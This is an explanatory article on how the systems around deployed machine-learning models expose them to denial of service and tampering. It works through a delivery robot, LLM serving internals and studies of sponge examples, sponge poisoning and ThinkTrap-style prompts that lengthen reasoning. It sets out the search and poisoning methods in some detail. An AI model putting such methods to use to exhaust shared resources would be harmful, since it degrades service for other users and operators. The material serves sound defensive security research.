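# How the systems around a deployed machine-learning model expose it to denial of service and tampering

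## What surrounds a deployed model and what an attacker can do to it

Denial of service (DoS) is any attack that makes a computer system stop responding, or respond too late to be useful. Tampering is the unauthorised change of a system's data, code or outputs. A machine-learning model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input to compute an output. Once an organisation deploys a model, other equipment has to supply the input, carry it over a network, do the arithmetic and act on the result. The model's deployment environment is everything it depends on or connects to while running. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) treats the deployed model as one software component among sensors, data stores and other parts. It sorts an attacker's possible targets into the learned model,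 its data, the software infrastructure, the run-time environment and the hardware.

### A delivery robot and its two models

One example is a small wheeled robot that carries parcels along city pavements. It has a camera, a satellite-positioning receiver, an on-board computer, and actuators, which are devices that turn commands into physical effects (here, motors and brakes). The computer runs an object detector, a model that takes a camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A planning program reads that list many times a second and steers or brakes in response.

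The detector cannot handle some situations, such as a handwritten notice on a door. When the robot meets one, the on-board computer sends a photograph and a question over the mobile network to a large language model in a cloud data centre. The model returns text, which the planner may turn into a new route or a command for the building's door system to open the door.

The two models work under very different time limits. Suppose the planner needs a new list of objects every 100 milliseconds and the detector normally takes 40. The remaining 60 milliseconds are slack, the time between a normal response and the deadline. An answer from the cloud can take several seconds, provided the robot has somewhere safe to wait. The robot's fallback is what it does when an answer is late, missing or suspect, such as stopping at the kerb and calling a human operator.

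### How the detector filters its boxes

In many object detectors, a neural network proposes candidate boxes and a separate step removes the redundant ones. The network usually proposes far more boxes than there are objects, because several overlapping boxes fit the same object about equally well. The separate step is usually non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

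A conventional network does about the same amount of arithmetic on every image of a given size, but the filter's work depends on what is in the picture. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in common implementations this work grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates. A hundred candidates make 4,950 pairs to compare, and ten thousand make about 50 million. The running time also depends on the confidence threshold, any cap on the number of candidates, and how the hardware handles the comparisons. Even so, anyone who can change what is in front of the camera has some influence over how long the detector takes.

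### How the language model answers

The robot's question travels over the mobile operator's network and the internet to an API server, the program that accepts requests from outside. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes what happens next in the August 2025 code of vLLM, an open-source serving engine, which is software that schedules many users' requests on the same model and hardware. The API server splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and attaches an identifier and a time stamp. It then picks the least busy of several copies of the engine, scoring each copy by four times its number of waiting requests plus its number of running ones. The request waits in that copy's queue until a scheduler finds room for it on the graphics processor (GPU). The tokens the model generates return to the robot through the API server.

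The model produces those tokens in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and generates the first token. During decoding, it generates one token per pass, each depending on all the tokens before it, until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending the request and receiving the first piece of the answer, including any time in the queue. Prefill is limited mostly by the GPU's arithmetic speed, while decoding is limited by how fast the GPU can read memory, because every pass has to load the weights to compute a single new token per request. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, and a user's wording can increase it.

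For each earlier token, every layer of the model needs two lists of numbers, called the key and the value. Recomputing them at each step would be wasteful, so the engine keeps them in GPU memory as the KV cache. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, the paper that introduced vLLM, worked out the size for OPT, a model with 13 billion weights:

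2 (key and value) × 5,120 numbers × 40 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 800 KB per token

A text of 2,048 tokens, the longest that OPT can handle, therefore takes up to 1.6 GB. On a GPU with 40 GB of memory, the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model filled about 65% and the cache had close to 30%, or about 12 GB, which is enough for about seven full-length requests. Many newer models store less per token than OPT but accept far longer texts.

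Earlier engines reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for each request, long enough for the longest possible answer. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory in these systems held real token data. They instead divided the cache into small blocks, 16 tokens each by default in vLLM, and allocated them as the text grew. Requests that begin with the same text can also share physical blocks and skip part of the prefill, as *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) explains. The engine then has to track which requests are using each block and when it can safely reuse one.

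A GPU is most efficient when it works on many requests at once, because it can load the weights once for all of them. If the engine fixes the batch in advance, every request in it waits for the longest answer to finish. Continuous batching, which *PersistentKV* (2026) traces to a serving system called Orca, removes that wait by letting requests join and leave the batch at every generation step. When the requests together need more memory than the GPU has, the scheduler either suspends some of the running ones or holds new ones back (Wang, Fan and colleagues, *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, 2026). The robot's question about the door may therefore share a batch and a pool of memory blocks with a student's essay and an attacker's prompt.

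### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually try to protect three properties. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, gives the standard US government wording. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. Integrity means that nobody can improperly modify or destroy it. Availability means "timely and reliable access to and use of information". For the robot's operator, confidentiality covers customers' addresses and the photographs of their doors, integrity covers the weights, the program code and the commands to the motors, and availability covers getting each answer before its deadline. Because access must be timely, a correct detection that arrives after the robot has rolled into the road is an availability failure.

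Integrity has a broader meaning in machine learning. In slides on the attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, Vassilev counts any attack that causes incorrect model output as an integrity violation. By this definition, someone who holds a life-size photograph of a pedestrian in front of the robot violates integrity without altering a file or breaking into a system, because the planner receives a false list of objects. Inaccurate output can also count as an availability failure. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* treats a content-moderation model as unavailable "in practical terms" if attackers have made it so inaccurate that it is useless. It is simpler to classify late and missing answers as availability failures and wrong answers as integrity failures.

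### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can reach

An attacker may want to stop the robot, alter what its models compute, or misuse what it controls, for instance by getting it to open a door. Smith and Ingram see attackers moving from the traditional aims of gaining privileges and spreading through a network towards affecting the AI system itself, such as by slowing it down or flooding it with false alarms.

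The NIST (2025) taxonomy lists an attacker's goals separately from their capabilities and knowledge. This separation is practical because the same effect can require very different access. For example, an attacker can lengthen a language model's answers by carefully wording a prompt, by supplying a document that the model will later read, or by flipping bits in its weights. Gu and colleagues point out that a projector aimed at a camera and a prompt typed into a public service are not equally practical threats, even if each slows its target tenfold.

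Five kinds of access matter for the robot:

- An ordinary user can send requests to the cloud service and read the replies, and normally pays for each token.
- A fellow tenant is an ordinary user whose requests happen to run on the same hardware as the robot's. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who has no privileges and cannot look up how full the KV cache is.
- Someone on the network can delay or drop traffic, and can read or change whatever lacks encryption.
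- Someone on the host can run code on the robot's computer or on the cloud server.
- Someone near the sensor needs no account at all, only a printed picture, a light or a radio transmitter.

The table follows the robot's data from the camera to the motors and marks the points that each of them could reach.

| Point on the path | Who can reach it | What could happen there |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and positioning receiver | Someone near the sensor | Glare blinds the camera; a false signal shifts the robot's position |
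| On-board computer and detector | Someone on the host; through the image, someone near the sensor | New code or weights change the detections; a crowded image slows the box filter |
| Mobile link and internet | Someone on the network or within radio range | The question or the answer arrives late, altered or not at all |
| API server | Any user | A flood of requests blocks it; a software flaw lets the attacker run code |
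| Scheduler and KV cache | Fellow tenant | Long requests use up the shared memory and the robot's question waits |
| Cloud GPU and its memory | Someone on the host, in some cases a fellow tenant | Changed weights produce wrong answers; a stopped process produces none |
| Planner, motors and door system | Anyone who can shape the model's output or send commands directly | The robot drives to the wrong place or opens a door for a stranger |

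An attacker who starts in one of these positions can move to another. For example, an ordinary user who exploits a serious flaw in the API server can gain access to the host and do everything that position allows.

### Floods and costly requests

The familiar kind of DoS attack is a flood. Attackers send more traffic than a system can handle, often from many hijacked machines at once, and exhaust its bandwidth or its table of open connections. Each request uses few of the victim's resources, so the attacker must send many. Operators respond by limiting each sender's request rate, filtering traffic and buying spare capacity.

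A few requests can do the same damage if each takes enough computation to process. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) showed this with the hash table, one of the most common structures in software. A hash table stores items in numbered buckets and uses a formula, the hash function, to compute each item's bucket from its name. With ordinary data, the items spread out and each insertion takes about the same short time. If all the names lead to the same bucket, the program has to compare each new item with every item already there, and the total work grows with the square of the number of items. Inserting 100,000 items then takes about five billion comparisons.

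Crosby and Wallach needed around an hour of computing to find roughly 100,000 colliding names for each of two versions of the programming language Perl. Loading a list into the version it targeted took almost two hours, compared with two seconds in the other version. They also attacked Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intruders. Using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem, they made it drop as much as 71% of its traffic after six minutes. The attack affected the web cache Squid much less, adding about 1.7 milliseconds of delay per request. Some programs already had limits that weakened the attack. One domain-name server stopped searching after 100 entries in a bucket, and the Apache web server accepted at most 100 header fields per request.

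The standard fix is to mix a random secret into the hash function at start-up, so that outsiders cannot predict which names collide. Programmers have not applied it everywhere. Cheung's *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8* describes a vulnerability that the server platform Node.js fixed only in March 2026. Its JavaScript engine used a secret when hashing ordinary text, but not when hashing text that looks like a whole number. A single request of about 2 MB could hang a fast laptop for around half a minute. Servers that accept only small requests were much harder to attack this way.

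Regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text, have a similar weakness. Many matching engines try one way to fit the pattern to the text, then backtrack and try another if it fails. For some patterns the number of ways doubles with every extra character, so thirty characters can take about a billion steps. According to *SoK* (Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, 2024), an attacker needs a backtracking engine, an ambiguous pattern, and a way to supply the text it is matched against. Engines that follow all the possibilities at once, a method that dates from 1968, take time proportional to the length of the text.

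The best-known failure of this type was an accident. In July 2019 Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for other websites, released a firewall rule with a badly written pattern that drove processors across its network to nearly 100% use. Engineers had mistakenly removed a safeguard against excessive processor use weeks earlier. The outage lasted 27 minutes and at one point cut the company's traffic by 80%. In *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, Graham-Cumming (2019) counted the steps needed to process text with a simplified form of the pattern: 23 for three characters and 555 for 22. The outage is good evidence of how much harm one inefficient pattern can do, but weaker evidence about deliberate attacks. Bhuiyan and colleagues reviewed 35 papers and found that almost none tested whether an attacker could exploit such patterns against a real system. Many mainstream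 pattern-matching engines have since added defences.

Gu and colleagues name both attacks as the closest classical relatives of latency attacks, in which a chosen input makes a model do far more computation than usual. Researchers called the earliest such inputs sponge examples. The detector's box filter takes quadratic time, much like an overfull hash bucket. In a language model, the number of decoding steps grows only in proportion to the length of the answer, so the attacker gains by making the answer very long. A rate limit that counts requests won't prevent this, because an ordinary-looking prompt that produces a very long answer is still one request. The attack is also harder to fix than the one on hash tables, where adding a random secret has almost no effect on honest users. A cap on answer length also cuts off people who need a long answer.

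## Why a model's security depends on the systems around it

Most of the attacks in the robot's table need no weakness in either of its models. The attacker gets in through the camera, the memory, the network link or the planner, and the detector may be working exactly as its developers intended. The general argument has three premises:

1. A running model's output depends on its weights, the code that executes it, the memory that holds both, and the input. The effects of that output depend on whatever carries it out.
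2. Other systems hold or carry each of these. A disk and a GPU hold the weights, an operating system runs the code, a sensor or a network supplies the input, and a planner or a person acts on the result.
3. Someone who controls one of those systems can change, delay or stop the result without finding any weakness in the model.

It follows that testing the model alone cannot show that a deployment is secure. Suppose a sensor turns the state of the world *w* into an input *s(w)*, the model *h* computes an output from it, and the planner *g* turns that output into an action:

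action = g(h(s(w)))

In a model test, engineers load a known copy of the weights onto a machine they trust, feed it stored examples and compare the outputs with the right answers. They learn something about *h* this way, but nothing about *s* or *g*, or about whether the machine in the field will still be running *h* next month.

Even the result for *h* depends on the inputs. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) explains that measured accuracy estimates the average error over some probability distribution of inputs. The estimate carries over to deployment only if the inputs there follow the same distribution. An attacker who can choose the inputs changes that distribution, and can pick rare cases that the model gets wrong but that barely affected its average. The paper also calls availability "ill defined for a model in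 isolation". A file of weights has no response time until someone runs it on particular hardware, behind a particular queue.

The third premise needs qualifying because attackers can have different degrees of control over a system. A network operator carrying an encrypted and authenticated message can delay or discard it, but cannot alter it unnoticed. A thief who copies the weights from a disk has not yet changed any of the model's outputs. An assessor therefore has to work out what an attacker could do by controlling each system.

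### The same weights in three places

The same file of weights could run on three machines. The first is a laptop with no network connection, whose owner types questions and reads the answers. The second is a hospital server, where the model reads scans and patient records and flags urgent cases for doctors. The third is the delivery robot's on-board computer.

An attacker has to get hold of the laptop or persuade its owner to load a malicious file, and a two-second delay is only a nuisance. The hospital's model depends on a records database, an image archive and hundreds of staff accounts. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) point out that an attacker who wants a false cancer diagnosis would find it much easier to edit the medical record than to fool the model with an altered scan and go undetected. Any passer-by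 can influence the robot's input, and a two-second delay uses up twenty planning cycles.

The three deployments use the same weights but are not equally secure, so their security depends on more than the weights. Any score computed from the weights alone would be the same for all three. The weights still matter, because replacing them with a copy that contains a hidden flaw would make all three deployments less secure.

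### A perfect model with a false picture

Suppose the robot's detector returns exactly the right boxes for every image it receives. An attacker feeds a recording of an empty pavement into the cable between the camera and the computer. The detector correctly reports no pedestrians in the recording, and the robot drives into a pedestrian in its path.

If an empty pavement and a recording of one give a robot's model the same input, the model must give the same answer for both, however accurate it is. To tell them apart, the robot needs evidence from another source, such as a second sensor or a cryptographic check that the image came from the camera, and an attacker can target that too.

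Researchers have carried out weaker versions of this attack. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes two in which the model was right and the attacker still succeeded. In one, the attackers altered pictures so that the software that prepares them for the model turned them into pictures of something else, which the model then labelled correctly. In the other, a projected human figure made real cars stop because the cars' developers had chosen to prioritize anything shaped like a person.

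### From shared computers to language models

The idea is much older than modern machine learning. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) sorted security violations on computers used by many people at once into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. Their examples of denial included disrupting a scheduling algorithm and firing a bullet into the computer. They also warned that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, like the robot's fellow tenant in the cloud.

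They mainly argued that proving a system secure would require anticipating every threat, because security is a negative requirement, meaning that no unauthorised use should ever happen. Concentrating on a single strong mechanism can therefore lead to "false confidence in the system as a whole". They added that errors which open an unwanted path go unnoticed in normal use, because normal users don't try such paths. An ordinary accuracy test misses these errors too, because it is a form of normal use.

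In 2006 Barreno and colleagues applied this way of thinking to learning systems. They separated attacks that influence training from attacks that probe a finished model, and attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. Research then turned largely to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes the resulting standard, which measures only *h*. A network counts as robust if it still classifies a certain percentage of altered test examples correctly.

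Papernot and colleagues had already described a wider threat model, which followed data from the sensor through the model to the resulting action. But they treated access to the computers that hold a model and its training data as a traditional access-control problem and left it out of their survey.

*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined the frameworks developers use to build models. These frameworks supply ready-made code for the arithmetic and for reading images and sound. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines of code and relied on 97 other Python modules, while the smaller Caffe had 127,000 lines and 137 dependencies. The team found dozens of flaws in three frameworks and their dependencies, and 15 of the flaws received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

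These flaws allowed three kinds of attack. A specially made sound file sent a padding routine into an endless loop and hung a sound classifier. A flaw in an image reader let data from the file spill into other parts of memory, where it could overwrite the model's answer. Another flaw let the team take remote control of the computer running a sample image classifier. None of these attacks depended on what the network had learned. The study was preliminary and covered old software versions, and the developers fixed many of the flaws, but new ones kept appearing. In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 3,049 vulnerabilities.

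The best-known slogan for this idea comes from a debate about misuse and is the title of Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), *AI safety is not a model property*. They use the example of a phishing email, which may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link in it. The harm lies in the linked page, which isn't shown to the model, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners. They add that this applies less strongly to accidents and adversarial inputs, and that some content is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system, and that blanket statements either way don't help. The security argument is only that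 testing the model is not enough, which is compatible with Cullen's reply.

Smith and Ingram observed in 2025 that most frameworks for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, still focus on the model. They describe a newer approach that also checks the AI component for conventional security flaws and tests how it performs in conditions unlike those it was developed in. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of the processes that companies use to build and run models, found that earlier surveys mostly treated each stage separately, even though the stages share infrastructure and early design decisions affect later risks.

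### What is different about machine learning

All software depends on the systems around it. A payroll program, for example, depends on its memory, its inputs and the bank that carries out its payments. Ordinary computer security therefore covers much of the problem for machine-learning models too, and an operator who neglects passwords and updates will gain little from specialised defences. However, two features of machine learning change the problem.

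The computing resources needed to produce an answer can depend heavily on the input, even when nothing is defective. For example, a language model is working as intended when it writes a very long answer to a question that calls for one.

Tampering can also look like an ordinary mistake. If a payroll program pays someone twice, an accountant can show that it broke a rule. When a detector misses a pedestrian, the image may just have been a hard one. Suppose the detector normally misses 2% of pedestrians and an attacker raises this to 3%. The operator would need to check the detector's results on about 1,400 pedestrians by hand to have an 80% chance of noticing the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Even that check could miss tampering that affected only one rare kind of image.

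Xiao and colleagues noted in 2017 that it is hard to tell insufficient training from deliberate manipulation. Similarly, in a University of Maryland article on flaws in two widely used serving engines, Brachfeld (2026) reports that language model users often mistake leaked or corrupted text for a hallucination, a statement the model has invented. An operator who makes the same mistake may retrain the model and leave the fault in the serving engine unfixed.

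Xiao and colleagues also found that coverage-guided fuzzing, a common method of finding bugs, works less well on models. A fuzzing tool generates many varied inputs and keeps those that make the program run new lines of code. Almost every image takes the same path through a neural network, so the tool gets little guidance about which inputs to try next.

### When the surroundings protect a weak model

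The systems around a model can also help defend it. Raff and colleagues distinguish robustness, a model's own resistance to adversarial inputs, from security, which includes the processes and infrastructure around it. They argue that most companies don't need robust models, because training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation and usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary data. Limiting who can submit inputs, adding hand-written rules and auditing a random sample of outputs may reduce the risk with smaller drawbacks.

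They support this with a simple calculation. Let *A* be the accuracy of the normal model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the normal model and that the robust one has the same error rate on attacks as on everything else. If all errors cost the same and training is free, the two models break even when

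z = A × p

If the original model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is less than 0.95 percentage points lower, which means above 94.05%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error. If an attack does 100 times as much harm, the robust model is the better choice by the same reasoning until it has lost about 47 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a large difference in harm can justify robustness. Their advice suits a shop's recommendation system better than a robot that might hit someone.

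Facebook's spam defences, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, show how much the layers around a model can do. The system looks for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual patterns of activity, before models judge the content itself. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. If each of the four layers independently let through 20% of attacks, only 0.16% would pass all four. Real layers are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figure would probably be higher.

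Restricting what a model can output is another form of protection. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an engineer's blog post, gives the example of an app that can answer only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", where even a very intelligent model could do no harm. This holds as long as the system can affect the outside world only through the model's answer. If the app read its photographs with one of the faulty image libraries that Xiao and colleagues studied, an attacker could take control of the computer despite the restriction on the model's answers.

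All of this supports the view that a model's security depends on the systems around it. It also means that a model test can't prove a deployment secure or insecure.

### Attacks that need only ordinary inputs

Protecting a model's environment isn't enough, because some attackers use the system as its operator intended. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants had six weeks to alter ten phishing pages so that they evaded seven machine-learning detectors but looked the same. They could submit any page and read the score. Without having to break into a server, four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using between 320 and 9,982 queries.

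The same can happen in a large commercial service. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied how Gmail checks attachments. A fast scan looks for known malware, a model called Magika helps identify the file type, and a scanner specialised in that type then examines the file. By changing 13 bytes, the team could make Magika misidentify a malicious file in 90% of cases, which sent the file to the wrong scanner. Working with Gmail's engineers, they confirmed that such files could get through the whole pipeline.

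One weak model mattered so much because of how the components were arranged. Magika's output determined which scanner checked a file, so one error was enough to bypass a much stronger defence. A spammer on Facebook, by contrast, has to get past every layer. Part of the remedy was to harden the model. After Google deployed the hardened version, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

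These cases show that securing the environment is not enough, which is consistent with the three premises. The Gmail case also shows that a model can be the weak point in another program's environment.

### How much laboratory attacks matter

Many published attacks use gradients, which show how to change each part of an input to increase the model's error. Computing them exactly requires the model's weights. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for such attacks outside the laboratory and found very little. A database of more than 1,600 AI failures returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then turned to 9,174 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022, and went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be deliberate evasions. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks such as blurring a logo, cropping it or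 changing the style of a company's name.

The study couldn't rule out gradient methods in any given case. Its sample also contained only pages about which the detector was unsure, so a more successful attack, one that made the detector confidently accept a malicious page, would never have reached the analysts.

Later work mostly supports this view. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks made without access to a model's weights succeed less often against real cloud services than the rates above 95% that researchers had claimed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detectors, which don't expose their gradients to outsiders and aren't built to answer outsiders' queries. Smith and Ingram conclude that conventional cyber attacks on an AI component are often more practical than mathematical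 ones if the attacker can get access to the system.

This is a good reason to fix exposed servers before worrying about unusual inputs, but laboratory attacks still matter because an ordinary break-in can make them practical. Raff and colleagues cite an evaluation in which attacks that always worked with full knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time with partial knowledge. They find robust models most useful after a data theft, or when a company ships its model to users who can reverse-engineer it. Gmail's attackers would not have needed to steal or reverse-engineer the model, because Google had published Magika with the weights it used in production.

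## Inputs that force a model to do excessive computation

Let *C(x)* be the resources a system uses to process an input *x*, measured in arithmetic operations, energy or time. In a latency attack, someone finds an input *x′* that the system accepts as valid and that is no larger than usual, but that makes *C(x′)* far higher than for ordinary inputs. The amplification factor is *C(x′)* divided by the value of *C* for an ordinary input. Most studies find these inputs by searching, which cannot rule out inputs that use even more resources. Gu and colleagues therefore reserve the term "worst case" for a maximum that someone has proved or exhaustively measured.

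A latency attack needs fewer requests than a flood and, unlike an adversarial example, can leave the model's answer correct. An operator who monitors only accuracy may not notice the attack until replies arrive late or a battery runs down.

### How a small input creates a lot of work

Gu and colleagues call the mechanism behind most of these attacks intermediate-work amplification. An early stage turns the input into intermediate items, and a later stage processes each item or pair of items. The attacker chooses an input that produces many items. These items are candidate boxes in the robot's detector and tokens in a language model.

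How much computation an attacker can force depends on why the amount varies between inputs. Engineers often reduce a system's average computation by letting it skip work that most inputs don't need. An early-exit network, for example, stops after a few layers once its confidence is high enough. An attacker can supply an image that keeps the confidence low, but this forces at most a full pass through all the layers. A language model instead repeats the same step until it produces an end marker, so the computation can keep growing until it reaches a limit the operator has set.

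| What the attacker increases | Expensive stage | How the cost grows | What bounds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active neurons | Arithmetic on a chip that skips zeros | In proportion | The cost without skipping |
| Candidate boxes | Comparing boxes in pairs | With the square of the number | A cap on candidates |
| Output tokens, including written reasoning | One pass through the model per token | In proportion | The output limit |
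| Tokens in the context | Attention, which combines each new token with the earlier ones | In proportion for each new token | The context window, the longest text the model can handle |

The square in the second row is the most that the box filter can need. If *n* boxes all surround one object, the first round deletes nearly everything and the filter needs only about *n* − 1 comparisons. If no two boxes overlap much, it deletes nothing, and the total is

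(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2

An attacker therefore gains most from false boxes scattered across the image.

Attention also has a quadratic term. If the prompt has *p* tokens and the answer has *L*, the model reads roughly *Lp* + *L*²/2 cached entries over the whole answer. The effect is small at moderate lengths. The 13-billion-parameter OPT model has 26 GB of weights and caches about 800 KB per token, so for a request running alone, even a full context of 2,048 tokens adds only about 6% to the memory that each pass reads. With the same storage per token, reading the cache would take as long as reading the weights at about 32,500 tokens. Until then, the time needed to generate an answer is close to proportional to its length.

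### Sponge examples

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced the first attacks of this kind in *Sponge Examples*. They observed that two inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of time and energy to process, and identified two causes.

An input can force a model to do more computation by increasing the number of tokens it processes. Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, produce more of them for unfamiliar words. The 16-letter word "athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, but a single typing error can turn it into seven. A strange input can also make a translation model write a very long output.

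The other cause is sparsity, the share of zeros among a network's intermediate values. Many networks replace every negative value with zero, and some specialised chips save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that activates more neurons produces fewer zeros, so these chips skip fewer multiplications and use more time and energy.

The team searched for inputs that require heavy computation in two ways. The first was a genetic algorithm, which starts with a pool of random sentences or images and measures how much computation each requires. The 10% that require the most become parents. For text, the algorithm joins the left part of one parent to the right part of another and then changes some words at random. It repeats this process for up to 1,000 rounds in the main experiments. An attacker can estimate the computation by counting operations if they have the weights,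 or by timing the replies if they don't.

The second search used gradients and so required the weights. It looked for an image that minimised

−Σ ‖aₗ‖₂

where *aₗ* is the list of activations in layer *l*, so that the values across all layers became as large as possible. The team used it only on images, because words cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can.

Translation models were the most vulnerable. For one English-to-German model, very short sponge inputs raised the GPU's energy use 28-fold and its running time 24-fold, while random strings of the same size raised the time by less than 50%. The attack had much less effect on two sentence-classification tasks, where it at most roughly doubled the energy use and added about 30% to the time. Inputs made for one translator also slowed three others, but only by factors of 1.6 to 3.3, compared with 43 on the original.

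On image classifiers, the searches raised energy use by only 1% to 3%, on a simulated chip that skips zeros. There was little room for a larger increase because ordinary photographs already made about 87% of the values in the network ResNet-18 non-zero, and the team calculated that no image could push this above 98%. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) later achieved similar effects with much simpler images that took a fraction of the computing time to produce.

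Shumailov and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Azure translation service without knowing its internals. They fixed the input at 50 characters and guided the genetic search by response times alone, making about 200,000 queries. Ordinary text took 1 millisecond on average, while the slowest sponge inputs took up to 6 seconds and produced translations thousands of characters long. The widely quoted factor of 6,000 comes from dividing the slowest result by a very small average, so the six seconds are more informative. The team sent one request at a time, at night, and measured only the delay to its own requests. The test showed that a paying customer could make a commercial model do much more work, but not whether other customers would have to wait.

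### Sponge poisoning

An attacker who can influence training can make every ordinary input expensive. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, considered a customer who pays another company to train a model, and a model trained jointly by many participants. The attacker alters some of the training updates so that they minimise

prediction error − λ × number of active neurons

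The weight λ sets how much accuracy the attacker will risk to increase energy use. Training needs a smooth function, so the team replaced the count of active neurons with a sum in which each activation *φ* contributes *φ*²/(*φ*² + *σ*). For a small *σ*, this is close to 1 for an active neuron and exactly 0 for an inactive one. Training with the measure from *Sponge Examples* made active neurons stronger without activating more of them. It raised energy use by less than 1% at best and in one case cut accuracy from 77% to 19%.

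Cinà and colleagues trained two networks on three sets of images and estimated their energy use with the chip simulator that Shumailov and colleagues had built. The largest effect was on VGG16, a large image classifier, trained on photographs of faces. An attacker who controlled 15% of the updates raised its energy use by 57%, while its accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.7%. Controlling 5% worked almost as well. For the smaller ResNet-18, trained on a standard set of object photographs, energy use rose by 23% and accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.9%.

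These figures are close to the maximum. If skipping zeros cuts a clean model's energy use to a fraction *r* of what it would otherwise be, an attack that removes the whole saving multiplies energy use by 1/*r*. For VGG16 on faces, *r* was 0.627, so an attack on sparsity could have raised energy use by at most about 59%.

A customer who tests only the accuracy of the finished model would find nothing wrong. Measuring its energy use is of limited help, because *r* ranged from 0.63 to 0.77 among the clean models, and an attacker can lower λ to stay under any limit the customer sets. Further training with the sign of the energy term reversed can repair the model, but this requires computation that the customer may have outsourced training to avoid. An attacker may not need to take part in training. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes an earlier method, SkipSponge, that produces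 a similar effect by editing the weights of a finished model.

### The cost of a long answer

For language models the simplest target is the length of the answer. Suppose a model writes 80 tokens per second, the operator allows at most 16,384 output tokens, and a million of them cost $10. The speed and the limit match the tests in *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), and the price is the one that *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-2025. Ignoring the prompt:

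| | Ordinary answer | Answer at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 200 | 16,384 |
| Time | 2.5 seconds | 3 minutes 25 seconds |
| Price | $0.002 | $0.16 |

Time and price both rise 82-fold. If the speed stays the same, ten such requests a minute keep about 34 answers in progress at once, compared with usually fewer than one for ten ordinary requests a minute.

On a paid service, though, the attacker would pay the operator about $98 an hour for those ten requests a minute. The attack makes more sense where access is free or has a flat price. Li and colleagues note that third-party providers offered several of the open models they tested on free tiers. The attack also makes sense where someone else pays, for instance if the attacker plants text in a document that a company's software later passes to a model.

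### Attacks on language and reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. These steps are output tokens like any others, so an attacker can make them longer even if the answer is one number. Gu and colleagues cite a report that a single innocuous-looking prompt led to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

ThinkTrap requires only the ability to send a prompt and see how long the reply is, which any user has. Searching for a prompt that produces a long reply is difficult because a 100-token prompt, with each token represented by 4,096 numbers, has more than 400,000 numbers to adjust. Li and colleagues reduced the search by using 20-token prompts and controlling each one with a list of 20 numbers. A fixed random matrix expands the list into token representations, and the program picks the nearest real tokens from the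 vocabulary of a public model. It sends the resulting prompt to the target and counts the tokens in the reply. An evolutionary algorithm then moves the 20 numbers towards values that produced longer replies.

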